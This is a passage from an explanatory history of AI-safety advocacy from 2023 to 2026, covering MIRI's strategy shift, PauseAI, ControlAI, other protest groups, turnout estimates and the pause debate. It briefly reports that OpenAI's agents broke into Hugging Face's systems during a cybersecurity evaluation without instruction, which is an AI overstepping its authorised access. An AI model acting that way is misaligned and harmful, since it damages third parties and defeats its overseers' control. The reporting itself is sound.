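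The directors' mistakes contributed to their defeat, but afterward it was much harder to tell a worried donor or student that the right people were in a position to influence decisions.

MIRI announced in January 2024 that it was changing its strategy and would probably put policy and public communication before research. Its goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Where governments were not ready for that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that the organisation had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop.

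Much of that hope came from the reception of the previous year's warnings. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, had attended a US Senate forum on AI. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened it by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was, while other senators and their staff took notes. MIRI wrote that it would not have predicted this at the start of 2023. It believed that the Overton window, the range of policies politicians can support without seeming extreme, had moved. In its May communications plan, MIRI (2024) said it wanted to "shatter" the window.

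The plan rejected most of the advice that people in the field had been giving each other for 15 years. Several people had told MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic, save up credibility and avoid seeming weird. MIRI answered that plenty of organisations already took that approach, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but gave the public a weaker message. It asked people who had long known about the risk but kept quiet to speak up, starting with their friends and families.

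At the start of 2024, MIRI's communications team had only two people. Rob Bensinger had largely done this work alone since 2014, and a colleague had joined him full-time the previous September. MIRI decided against investing in grassroots advocacy or protests, which it did not think suited its strengths, although some of its staff went to protests as individuals. It wanted voters to put pressure on politicians but left the organising to others.

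Donald Trump's return to the White House in January 2025 led more people in AI safety to appeal to the public. He repealed Biden's executive order, and in February his vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. People who favoured moderate demands had already been disappointed the previous autumn, when California's governor vetoed a fairly mild safety bill. The old fears about cranks and timelines remained, but people had stayed quiet partly to keep their access to government, and advisers who had lost that access had little left to lose by speaking up.

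### The book and the statement on superintelligence

On 16 September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It became a New York Times bestseller, and The New Yorker and The Guardian put it on their lists of the year's best books. MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) offered reading groups discussion questions and help with copies and facilitators. MIRI had used its Harry Potter giveaway to look for a few gifted researchers, but now it wanted ordinary readers to understand the argument.

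A bestseller can still reach only a small share of voters, and sales don't show how many readers agreed. But the book tested an old belief that the case was too intricate to convey accurately to a mass audience. Its title states the claim in six words, and commercial publishers and mainstream critics took it seriously.

Five weeks later, on 22 October, the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The second condition was a departure because it would let the public refuse superintelligence even if experts agreed it was safe. The Asilomar principles had described what superintelligence should be for, and the 2023 letter had called for experts to set the rules during a pause.

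The signatories were an unlikely group. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, named the couple alongside Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) also named the rapper will.i.am. The Future of Life Institute counted eight Nobel laureates and almost 65,000 signatures in its next newsletter. The total has since passed 134,000, more than four times that of the 2023 letter. Hinton, who had not signed that letter while he was at Google, signed this one.

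The breadth of the list of signatories mattered more than its length. People in the field had long worried that campaigning would tie AI safety to one political party and turn the other against it. Because both Bannon and Prince Harry signed, the statement was hard to link to either party. But signing a statement takes little effort, and the signatories had not agreed on who would enforce a ban or how.

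### A wider audience in 2026

The next year, warnings came increasingly from people with no background in the field. In March 2026 a broad coalition issued the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which objects to companies replacing people in ever more roles and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. Senator Bernie Sanders, a longtime critic of billionaires' power, began warning publicly of AI's existential risks and called for democratic control of the technology. The documentary *The AI Doc* brought the subject to cinemas.

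These newcomers further weakened the "no audience" argument, but their arrival is little evidence that the field had become persuasive. Many people who listened to Sanders were already angry about jobs and the wealth of technology companies, so they had reasons to want limits on AI whether or not they believed it could kill everyone.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Until then, people warning about loss of control had relied mostly on arguments, thought experiments and laboratory tests. Now they could point to AI systems that had attacked another company's computers without anyone telling them to. The incident damaged trust in the companies and weakened the comforting view that such behaviour was far off. But officials could still treat it as a cybersecurity problem and respond by protecting computers better, without concluding that companies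 should stop building more capable systems.

### Did the field change, or only its audience?

A good deal of evidence supports a simpler explanation of these years, that the field's views barely changed while the public became willing to listen. Yudkowsky had expected disaster for years before 2023. Two of the three developments MIRI cited as reasons for its new strategy concern how other people responded to warnings. And after MIRI lost faith in research, it did not campaign for two years, until ChatGPT created an audience for its warnings.

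The account fits the Future of Life Institute best. The institute had campaigned against autonomous weapons since 2015, and Buterin's gift had made it rich in 2021. It was already willing to campaign publicly and needed only a time when a letter about AI would make the front page.

It fits other cases less well. Hendrycks and Grace had both changed direction before ChatGPT came out. Grace's conversations with drivers also suggest that members of the public had been open to the argument for years, even if they rarely thought about AI. People began to think about AI more in November 2022, and the field had perhaps mistaken their earlier lack of interest for resistance.

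Everyone in the field gained the same audience within the same few months, but only some used it, which is the strongest evidence that a reachable public was not enough to cause the turn to campaigning. MIRI began to campaign, while the safety teams at AI companies and the field's main funder did not. MIRI differed from them in that it no longer expected research to succeed in time. So the new audience probably explains when the change came, and the loss of hope in research, together with distrust of the companies, explains much of who took part. This explanation relies heavily on MIRI's own description of its motives, written after the fact, but remarks by Soares and Yudkowsky in 2020 and 2021 support it.

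### Who did not change course

Some people kept trying to exert influence privately because they thought it was working. In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, the AI company researcher who had chosen to advise decision-makers said the plan had "fared pretty well", but admitted that the public would not see much evidence of it.

Within MIRI, Lisa Thiergart dissented in a footnote to the January 2024 announcement, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength. Thiergart thought that scientific advisers, regulators and lab managers needed rigorous technical arguments and workable safety standards more than the public needed philosophical arguments. Thiergart also expected to achieve more by influencing the labs than by hoping for substantial regulation in the next one to three years. Nearly three years later, no government has agreed to the halt that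 MIRI wants, which supports Thiergart's doubts about regulation. The case for influencing the labs looks weaker, since they have loosened some of their promises.

Others still had hope for research. One reader of the announcement guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. The reader compared them to the physicists of the late 1800s, who spent decades looking for the ether until Einstein dropped the assumption behind the search. In the reader's view, the field needed more people with strange ideas, and a general turn to policy would make them scarcer. Another reader worried that if alignment research appeared to make progress, MIRI's reputation might suffer and people might stop listening to its other warnings, even if the progress was an illusion. A MIRI staff member replied that MIRI's case did not rest entirely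 on the difficulty of alignment, but that MIRI would not hide that point either. The staff member admitted that they would be much less keen on government intervention if alignment were not so difficult.

People also disagreed about how great the danger was. In the forum discussion of the TIME article, one commenter accepted that Yudkowsky's plan made sense for somebody who put the chance of doom above 99%. But the commenter put it below 20%, and thought the plan was "absolutely insane" for anyone who did, because bombing Chinese data centres could start a nuclear war. The commenter was still "genuinely frightened" of AI.

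Alexander had argued in 2022 against making enemies of the AI companies. His *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares, in Astral Codex Ten, described the remaining split. Those he called incrementalists thought that a moderate tone kept them on good terms with universities, industry and government. MIRI thought the public was tired of cautious, rehearsed messages and might rise up against AI if someone made the case plainly. Alexander observed that each side was saying what it believed, and that each also happened to think its own message was better public relations.

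## How the new campaigns work

MIRI wanted voters to put pressure on politicians but left the organising to others, and several small groups took it on. In October 2023 a newsletter from Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported a day of PauseAI protests around the world. It also announced another protest at Bletchley Park, where the British government was about to hold a summit on AI safety, and mentioned a bigger campaign in London by the group ControlAI.

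By late 2026 the groups differed mainly in whom they targeted. PauseAI recruited voters, ControlAI lobbied legislators, and Stop AI and Stop the AI Race confronted the companies. Organisers from the climate and labour movements joined the campaigns that year with a much longer list of complaints.

### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started PauseAI in 2023 on the chat service Discord. The first members met in weekly group calls, and individual volunteers founded groups in their own countries, often by handing out leaflets or writing to politicians. A handful of people came to the first protest, in May 2023. By mid-2026, about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, according to da Rui and Fournes.

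PauseAI asks for a binding treaty that halts the training of the most capable AI systems everywhere, with ways to verify compliance and a permanent enforcement body. It does not ask any country to stop alone. Da Rui and Fournes call the pause a means of preventing catastrophe and say they would back a better means if one emerged. But they think a movement can rally only behind a single clear demand.

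PauseAI's strategy focuses on politicians who already agree with it but do not act. In its hypothetical example, an expert from ControlAI briefs a member of the European Parliament and convinces her, but she does nothing because acting would mean fighting an industry that her government is courting, and her voters do not write to her about AI. Something similar happened at PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian MEP, agreed with the group but asked for more public support. PauseAI wants to build a constituency that provides this support, so that acting in public is about as easy for a politician as agreeing in private.

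This is plausible, though asking for more public support can also be a polite way to decline. Da Rui and Fournes concede that countries reached a moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency behind it. They argue that AI needs such a constituency because companies and governments have much stronger reasons to continue with AI than they had with cloning.

Da Rui and Fournes say that experts make the argument when they brief politicians, and that letters show how many voters care enough to write. This is their reply to people who doubt that a flood of clumsy letters would persuade anybody. They borrow from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought that movements impress leaders through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment.

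PauseAI still has far fewer volunteers than it wants. Its British branch would like 10,000 dedicated volunteers, about 15 for each of the country's 650 parliamentary constituencies. In spring 2026, perhaps 100 people turned up fairly reliably when asked, or one for every six or seven constituencies. About 20 volunteers spent more than three hours a month on behind-the-scenes work.

The plan is to close that gap by having organisers train other organisers, as Ella Baker did in the American civil rights movement. In Germany, a full-time volunteer helps a newcomer plan a first event, travels to the newcomer's city and hands out leaflets there. The new group then joins a monthly call with the others, and the national chapter tries to keep it going if its leader moves away. PauseAI also runs a training conference, PauseCon. About 80 people from 15 countries attended the one in Brussels, and within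 weeks some of them had founded a Belgian branch.

Local groups are slow to build, but they may help turn sympathisers into campaigners. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. All the applicants already believed in the cause. Ties to other participants and earlier experience of organising distinguished those who went from those who withdrew more than strength of conviction did. If the same holds for AI, a persuasive film will produce many sympathisers, but few will become campaigners unless somebody they know invites them to a meeting.

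National chapters run most of their own affairs under a shared charter, but the international organisation can revoke their licence to use the name. It wants this power because fast growth could pull the group away from its purpose, and there are already signs of this. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, replying to the appeal, estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. PauseAI also uses these concerns in its campaigns. One from 2026, "AI is not just coming for your job", started with employment and moved on to catastrophe. In France, it included three simultaneous demonstrations and an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers.

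PauseAI US is a separate organisation that cooperates only informally with the others. Holly Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist, runs it and directs much of its work at Congress. It shares PauseAI's basic demand, but Elmore's public criticism of AI company employees makes its tone harsher. Da Rui and Fournes, by contrast, try hard to look moderate and appeal across the political mainstream.

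### ControlAI

ControlAI began in 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, a London AI company. Its campaigns have covered deepfakes and the growth of frontier models, according to the Longterm Wiki, a reference site. The group now puts the risk of extinction first. Its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, opens with experts who compare the danger to nuclear war, and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence.

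ControlAI launched its main strategy, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, in March 2025. The plan is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then inform every relevant person in the democratic process. An outside assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lists lawmakers, the executive branch and the civil service among those people. ControlAI adopted the plan because it thought others were tackling the problem "secretively, slowly, and undemocratically", according to a passage preserved on the Longterm Wiki. That is a harsh but reasonable description of how insiders had worked since 2016.

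A briefing is only partly an outside method, because it is still a conversation between a professional and a politician. It differs from the older inside methods because ControlAI makes the same demand to everyone and wants politicians who agree to say so publicly. ControlAI also involves ordinary voters. Its *How to Help* asks supporters to contact their own representatives and cites the group's British campaign as proof that this works.

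A campaigners' *cheat sheet* records what ControlAI learned from more than 140 briefings. It advises campaigners to admit ignorance readily, to try new arguments on politicians' staff, who are candid about what works, and never to leave a politician with a huge problem and nothing to do about it. One politician in three took a public stance after hearing the case. Early critics were wrong to warn that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction".

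That figure partly contradicts PauseAI's story of the convinced MEP who does nothing, because these politicians acted without an organised constituency behind them. But signing a statement is much easier than voting for a law that a rich industry opposes, so PauseAI may still be right that convinced politicians won't vote for such a law without organised support.

Briefing lawmakers is at least quick. ControlAI reports that, with one employee in each country, it went from about 50 lawmakers briefed in Canada and Germany to more than 100 in two months. The two lower houses have about 970 members in total, so at that pace the two employees would need roughly three more years to brief everyone. ControlAI could shorten this by hiring, which is a large part of the plan's appeal, since one competent employee can brief a legislator but building a constituency takes thousands of volunteers.

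### Blockades and hunger strikes

Stop AI, a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent worldwide ban on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices as civil disobedience, and police have arrested several of them. They welcomed the prospect of a trial because they hoped to plead necessity, the defence that a person may break a minor law to prevent a much greater harm. In November 2025 an investigator for the public defender walked on stage at a San Francisco theatre and served Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a subpoena to testify. The group says it is non-violent, although that month it broke with a co-founder whose behaviour had alarmed other members.

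Stop AI has few people, but it can succeed on its own terms because half a dozen protesters in a doorway can make the news. PauseAI, by contrast, holds marches to show politicians how large and serious its constituency is, according to Da Rui and Fournes, who say that looking like rebels would damage its credibility. A small march is therefore a poor result for PauseAI, even if it gets good coverage.

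Some campaigners have gone further and held hunger strikes. In early September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, stopped eating outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices and called on the company to stop the race to build more powerful AI. He went without food for about a month. A few days after Reichstadter began, Michael Trazzi started a week-long strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, where Denys Sheremet joined him.

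Trazzi's demand was more modest than Reichstadter's, and cleverer. He wanted Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier AI if the other leading companies agreed to do the same. The companies usually defend themselves by arguing that a careful developer should not stop alone, but a conditional promise would not require that. It also fits the game in Katja Grace's essay, where each player does best by holding back as long as the other does too.

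The promise would have been both easy to make and weak, because nobody could enforce it and a company could always say that some rival, perhaps in China, had not really agreed. Even so, it might have made it harder for a company to present the race as something that nobody could end.

Trazzi then organised Stop the AI Race, which applied the idea to more companies. Intelligibberish's *Anti-AI Protest Movement Grows* (2026) reported plans for its march in San Francisco on 21 March 2026, targeting Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

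Demands on the companies had grown more specific by November, when protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters as its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable versions of themselves, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest* (2026). The idea on their placards was close to the one that had persuaded Yudkowsky in 2008 that politics would be too slow.

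### Video creators

Some money has gone to video makers rather than protesters. The Future of Life Institute funds creators who cover AI risk. ControlAI sponsors videos on established channels, including the popular science channel SciShow, and directs viewers to tools for writing to their representatives. The careers service 80,000 Hours runs its own channel, AI in Context, and the Frame Fellowship in San Francisco trains people to make videos about AI safety.

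These programmes reverse effective altruists' 2017 advice to one another to prefer long conversations to mass media. A creator can explain the argument at length to an audience that already trusts them, so more of the detail probably survives than in a newspaper headline. But payment makes that trust fragile, because viewers may wonder whether a sponsored creator believes the message. Videos also leave most viewers alone with their worry. PauseAI believes other groups are already spending heavily on mass communication, so it concentrates on giving worried people something to join.

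### Organisers from other movements

Pull the Plug began in Britain at the end of 2025. Its founders were Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who had helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion. The group wants citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would make legally binding decisions about how companies may develop AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* notes that climate campaigners have often asked for such assemblies, usually with little success.

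Pull the Plug and PauseAI led a march on 28 February 2026 through King's Cross, London, past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. The official demand was that the heads of the leading AI companies publicly support a pause (PauseAI, 2026). PauseAI added that Hassabis had already said he would support one in principle, and asked the others to follow.

Many of the marchers had come for other reasons. Data centres and their water use were among the most common topics when Transformer talked to them. An illustrator had made a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". One speaker, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, hardly mentioned AI. But one man with a master's degree in computational intelligence feared that an AI might turn him into a paperclip, a reference to Bostrom's thought experiment in which a machine with the goal of making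 paperclips uses up everything on Earth to make them.

Irreplaceable, a similar but much broader campaign, began in the United States that August. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) describes its founders as climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions. They wanted to express people's anxiety and anger about AI and to obtain federal legislation. On 20 October they held a walkout in about 50 cities and on college campuses, with the slogan "Freeze AI Now".

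The slogan comes from the early 1980s campaign for a nuclear weapons freeze. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* recalls the million people who filled Central Park in June 1982. It lists 18 partner organisations, including Stop the AI Race. Most of the others, such as National Nurses United, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement, had little to do with AI until recently.

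Irreplaceable freely uses warnings from people who fear that AI could cause human extinction. Its page quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who wrote in September that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. But the campaign itself appeals to people who do not want to give up their careers, backyards or privacy. One of the signs outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

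Hubinger's warning also brought people to PauseAI. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and news media reported both men's remarks. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported that campaigners took the warning to Downing Street a week later. Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026) reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. Joseph Miller, the group's director, said that "suddenly the message clicks".

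London then had two more marches, both from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. PauseAI UK organised the one on 21 November. Some marchers there carried placards calling AI the stupidest way to die, according to Anadolu's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* (2026). Three marchers interviewed for Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* (2026) talked about extinction or existential risk. One, aged 33, admitted that this sounded like science fiction and said he considered cybersecurity a separate but important worry.

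Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug organised the march on 5 December, in which protesters walked behind giant satirical heads of Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft, environmental damage and the spread of data centres as reasons for the march. It does not mention extinction, although some placards read "Stop AI before it stops us", according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026).

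PauseAI, PauseAI US, ControlAI, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race all put extinction or loss of control first, even when they recruit people through other worries. Pull the Plug puts the present effects of AI first. Irreplaceable uses the extinction warnings but talks mostly about jobs, communities and the power of technology companies. The groups can look alike at a protest, but their different priorities would matter a good deal if a government offered to protect jobs or restrict data centres without limiting the training of frontier models.

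### Counting the marchers

Counts of the February march in London range from 100 to "thousands". *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (Evans, 2026) gives the low figure, which covers only the rally before the march set off. *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (Extinction Rebellion UK, 2026), by a volunteer who took part, describes thousands of marchers. The higher figure is very hard to believe, because both organising groups gave much lower numbers and neither had any reason to play down its success.

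Most reports put attendance at 300 or 500, but the two figures measure different things. Transformer gives an estimate of 300 people at the peak, and reports Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for everyone who came at any point in the day, including the assembly afterwards. The figure of 300 is better for comparing marches, since PauseAI UK generally counts the largest crowd present at one time. It is still rough, because the crowd was too big for anyone to see all at once.

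Two estimates suggest that PauseAI brought between 75 and 150 of the 300 people. PauseAI UK thought that it and Pull the Plug had brought roughly equal numbers, while one participant guessed from the sign-ups that Pull the Plug had brought three times as many as PauseAI.

Mills puts attendance on 21 November at around 1,000, while Anadolu reports "hundreds". Both would be right if slightly fewer than 1,000 people came. The higher figure may well have come from the organisers, since Mills repeats their description of the rally as their largest ever. Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026) reports that several hundred people gathered in Stockholm on 5 December to ask for a pause, so protests of this size no longer happen only in London.

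| Date | Protest | Turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | PauseAI UK's first protest, London | 2 | Foot |
| Summer 2025 | PauseAI, London | a few dozen | Transformer |
| 28 February 2026 | PauseAI and Pull the Plug, London | 100 at the opening rally | Evans |
| | | more than 300 | PauseAI |
| | | 300 at the peak, 500 over the day | Transformer |
| | | up to 500 | Intelligibberish |
| | | "thousands" | Extinction Rebellion UK |
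| 20 October 2026 | Irreplaceable's walkout, at OpenAI in San Francisco | about two dozen | KQED |
| November 2026 | Protest at Anthropic's stock market debut, San Francisco | more than 100 | IBTimes UK |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI UK, London | around 1,000 | Mills |
| | | "hundreds" | Anadolu |
| 5 December 2026 | Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, London | "hundreds" | Mills |
| 5 December 2026 | PauseAI Sweden, Stockholm | several hundred | Techkoll |

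The walkout drew two dozen people in San Francisco, a small turnout for a coalition of 18 organisations. At that rate, the 50 cities would have drawn about 1,200 people nationally, but one site on a Tuesday is a poor guide to turnout elsewhere.

The two late marches in London make a better comparison, since they followed the same route two weeks apart. PauseAI's march, which was about extinction, seems to have drawn at least as many people as the one about AI's present harms, even though Extinction Rebellion had years of experience organizing large protests. This is weak evidence, because some people may not have wanted to march twice in two weeks. It still counts against the old assumption that ordinary people will turn out over jobs or water but never over something as strange as superintelligence.

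### When would a march reach a million?

In spring 2026 PauseAI UK estimated that attendance at its protests had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, starting from 300 people in February 2026, attendance would reach a million at the end of 2032, after 11.7 doublings, or 82 months.

The starting number makes surprisingly little difference. With PauseAI's half of the February crowd, 150 people, the date moves to the summer of 2033, and with Pull the Plug's 500 it moves to the summer of 2032. The doubling time matters much more. The November march came almost nine months after the February one, and the trend predicted about 710 people for it. The reports allow for anything from a few hundred to 1,000, which leads to very different forecasts:

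| Turnout on 21 November | Doubling time since February | First march of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12 months | autumn 2037 |
| 710 | 7 months | end of 2032 |
| 1,000 | 5 months | early 2031 |

An ordinary dispute about the size of one crowd changes the date by more than six years, so none of these dates is reliable. Miller offered the seven-month figure to show that the protests were growing, and he does not treat it as precise.

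The growth may not even be exponential. Attendance depends heavily on how hard the organisers work, and a protest in February 2025 fell below the trend because Miller had been busy with other things. Supporters of a second organisation added to the total at the February 2026 march, so not all of the increase reflects growth in PauseAI. The early figures are so low that a few extra people could have doubled them. The trend also can't continue indefinitely, because at one doubling every seven months a London march would need the entire UK population by mid-2036.

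PauseAI UK expects fast growth for a reason that does not depend on the curve. It thinks people differ in how much evidence they need before they worry about superhuman AI, and that each advance in AI gives more of them enough evidence. On this view, AI companies' own advances bring in many of the campaign's supporters. The events of September 2026 fit this idea fairly well, although a warning from people inside the industry triggered them, not a new AI capability.

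But steady growth would probably come too late for PauseAI's purposes. Da Rui and Fournes want to reach a critical mass within two to three years. If turnout doubled every seven months, it would reach about 10,600 three years after the February march, which is a respectable crowd but too small to worry a prime minister.

The group's hopes therefore depend on a sudden jump in participation. Da Rui and Fournes use the phrase "moment of the whirlwind", borrowed from the protest writers Mark and Paul Engler, for a shock after which far more people take part than a movement could mobilize by itself. In PauseAI UK's most ambitious scenario, an AI catastrophe that falls short of extinction makes millions of people fear for their lives. The group then calls a million-person march in Westminster, and the prime minister agrees to open talks on a global pause.

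A sceptical reader of that scenario put the chance of continued growth at 50%, the chance of a suitable catastrophe at 10% and the chance that the government would respond at 10%, which multiply to 0.5%. Miller objected that the last two are not independent, because a government is much more likely to respond just after a catastrophe, and he put the chance of the catastrophe at 30%. With an even chance of a response, the result is 7.5%. Both results are guesses, but Miller's objection is correct, and it shows how much the plan depends on a catastrophe, which campaigners cannot arrange and would not want to.

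Campaigners can prepare for major events, and PauseAI has built a system for alerting its volunteers quickly after one. The surge of September 2026, when tens of thousands of people joined the campaign in a few days, was a small test of how well a movement of this size can use such a moment. If 20,000 people joined, the largest march that followed, ten weeks later, drew a crowd at most one-twentieth that size.

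## The dispute over inside and outside strategies

Many people who share the campaigners' fears about AI think campaigning could make the danger worse. The two sides have argued about this since 2023, mostly on effective altruist and rationalist forums.

### The case for working on both sides

In 2023, Holly Elmore, who now runs PauseAI US, made the case to effective altruists for public campaigning. She came from animal advocacy, where some groups work with the meat industry and others attack it. The Good Food Institute welcomes investment by the meat producer Tyson Foods in a start-up that makes meat without slaughter, while the Humane League campaigns against Tyson on social media. More radical activists might break into farms at night and film the animals. Elmore argued that a company attacked in this way is more willing to make promises to a moderate group, so inside and outside work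 strengthen each other.

Almost nobody in AI safety was pursuing an outside strategy. Elmore thought this had made sense while politicians dismissed the risk as science fiction, but that it no longer did after ChatGPT. She expected public pressure to help insiders directly. The Alignment Research Center, for example, could test a company's models only if the company let it. She wrote that if the public were alarmed enough, companies might beg to be tested.

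Several people had told her that clumsy advocates would offend the companies and damage the field's relationships in Washington. She replied that radical vegans often make it easier for "the reasonable ones" to be heard, and that the field had become too large for outsiders to blame all of it for what one member did. She also pointed out that Washington's AI safety insiders had been beginners about five years earlier.

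Others complained that a demand for a pause was too vague to become law. Elmore answered that legislators write the details anyway, and that a campaign has to show them what the public wants the law to achieve. Even a crude law could delay AI development. US federal agencies take an average of 3.4 years to complete an environmental assessment, and some experts expected dangerous AI within five years. But a delay helps only if people use it to make AI safer, and some of her readers doubted that they could.

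### The pause debate of September 2023

That month the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether to push for a pause. *Debate series* (2023) lists eleven participants, including researchers from MIRI, Redwood Research and an unnamed major AI laboratory, and describes only Elmore as a pause advocate. *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, notes that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous but disagreed on what "pause" meant, whether a pause was possible and whether it would help.

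In the sharpest attack, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI argued that researchers make AI safe by trying a method, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. She said a pause would stop them from doing this on anything stronger than GPT-4. She thought the field had already been through something like a pause before 2020, when it had no general-purpose systems to study and produced mostly misleading theory.

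Elmore takes the opposite view. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she predicted that meaningful technical safety work would come only after a pause, when an outside regulator had real power. This dispute stems from a disagreement about how hard alignment is. Belrose was optimistic because engineers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. She thought ordinary training would therefore almost surely weaken a network's secret plan to kill people. But engineers can read billions of numbers without understanding them, and Belrose's argument depends on training removing bad plans that nobody has noticed.

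Her point about research has also weakened since 2023, when a pause would have left researchers with GPT-4. A pause now would leave them with far more capable systems that they do not yet fully understand.

Belrose's second objection was that hardware would keep improving if governments paused only the training of new models. The computing power that a given sum could buy would double every 2.5 years, growing 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. When the pause ended, developers could use all that computing power at once, and AI might advance too fast for anyone to correct mistakes. Elmore accepted that this could, in principle, make a pause too dangerous. She suggested that governments could control chip production or raise the permitted amount of computing power in scheduled steps. Belrose doubted that real governments would carry out such careful plans.

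The participants also argued about the international consequences of a pause. Belrose expected a pause in a few Western countries to drive research underground or to countries that cared less about safety. She also thought that deciding when to end it would become a culture war, and that the pausing countries might be tempted to attack the others. Rob Bensinger of MIRI favoured a pause, but through an agreement among many countries (Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*). Belrose thought such an agreement very unlikely, and feared that a body strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. When a critic defended a temporary pause as a step towards international rules, she replied in the comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that calling a pause a stop-gap does not mean a treaty will follow.

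A reader of *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire (Guest Post)* said the crux of the whole discussion was whether other countries would join. Some of the apparent opposition to a pause disappears once people specify a treaty. In June 2025 an effective altruist guessed that most of the community opposed a pause because they thought it would raise the overall risk, and cited the researcher Carl Shulman. Elmore replied, in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, that Shulman had told her he meant a pause by one country alone, which PauseAI does not ask for either.

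Belrose's best point still holds after this clarification. Campaigners ask for a treaty, but each of them lobbies one government, which might pass a weak national law instead. Anyone judging a campaign has to consider the law it is likely to produce as well as the treaty they request.

In *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* (2023), Stephen Clare accepted that a pause might be sound policy but objected to it as a slogan. Clare noted that people who oppose new housing near their homes seldom say they are against building, and instead call themselves campaigners for affordable housing or the environment. The comparison suggests that demanding strict conditions could slow AI more than demanding a halt. Elmore had defended the slogan as hard to misunderstand, whereas "regulate AI" can mean almost anything and "align AI" needs a long explanation.

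One contributor, Remmelt, pointed out that many other communities also wanted to stop the big technology companies. Readers gave Remmelt's post 28 points and Belrose's 141, according to *AI pause debate*. Three years later, one of the field's main disputes is whether to ally with those communities.

### Capture and artificial grass roots

In early September 2025 the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that the field should give up on a popular movement. He expected that one could grow only by recruiting people angry about jobs, inequality or technology companies, and that those people would then take it over because their concerns are easier to campaign on.

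Leicht thought AI safety was unusually vulnerable to this because its demands have to keep changing, while supporters join for a specific demand and tend to see any change as betrayal. A movement formed in 2023 around a halt at GPT-4's level would have had an unworkable demand two years later. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but AI safety campaigners have no similar count to show whether the risk of extinction has fallen.

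PauseAI relies on organisation to prevent a takeover. Da Rui and Fournes explain that it can revoke a branch's licence, supplies approved training material, and watches for branches whose messages drift. They also argue that voters organised around catastrophic risk would help any serious safety law, even if a pause never came.

Leicht's argument about changing demands applies more to technical thresholds than to a ban on superintelligence, a demand that stays the same as new models are released. But legislators would have to define superintelligence, which would bring back technical thresholds. Leicht's argument about how politicians would respond to a vague movement is stronger. If they hear only that people want AI regulated, they can pass something popular that does nothing about loss of control.

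Leicht also feared that organisers would undermine existing support. In mid-2025, 99 US senators voted to strike down a proposed ban on state AI laws. Leicht credited public opposition, voiced by Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, and thought it had worked because it was clearly genuine. If AI safety donors had been paying to stir it up, the ban's supporters could have called it astroturf (a fake grass-roots campaign). Officials in Trump's administration were already tracking the field's funding and dismissing advice they could trace to its big donors.

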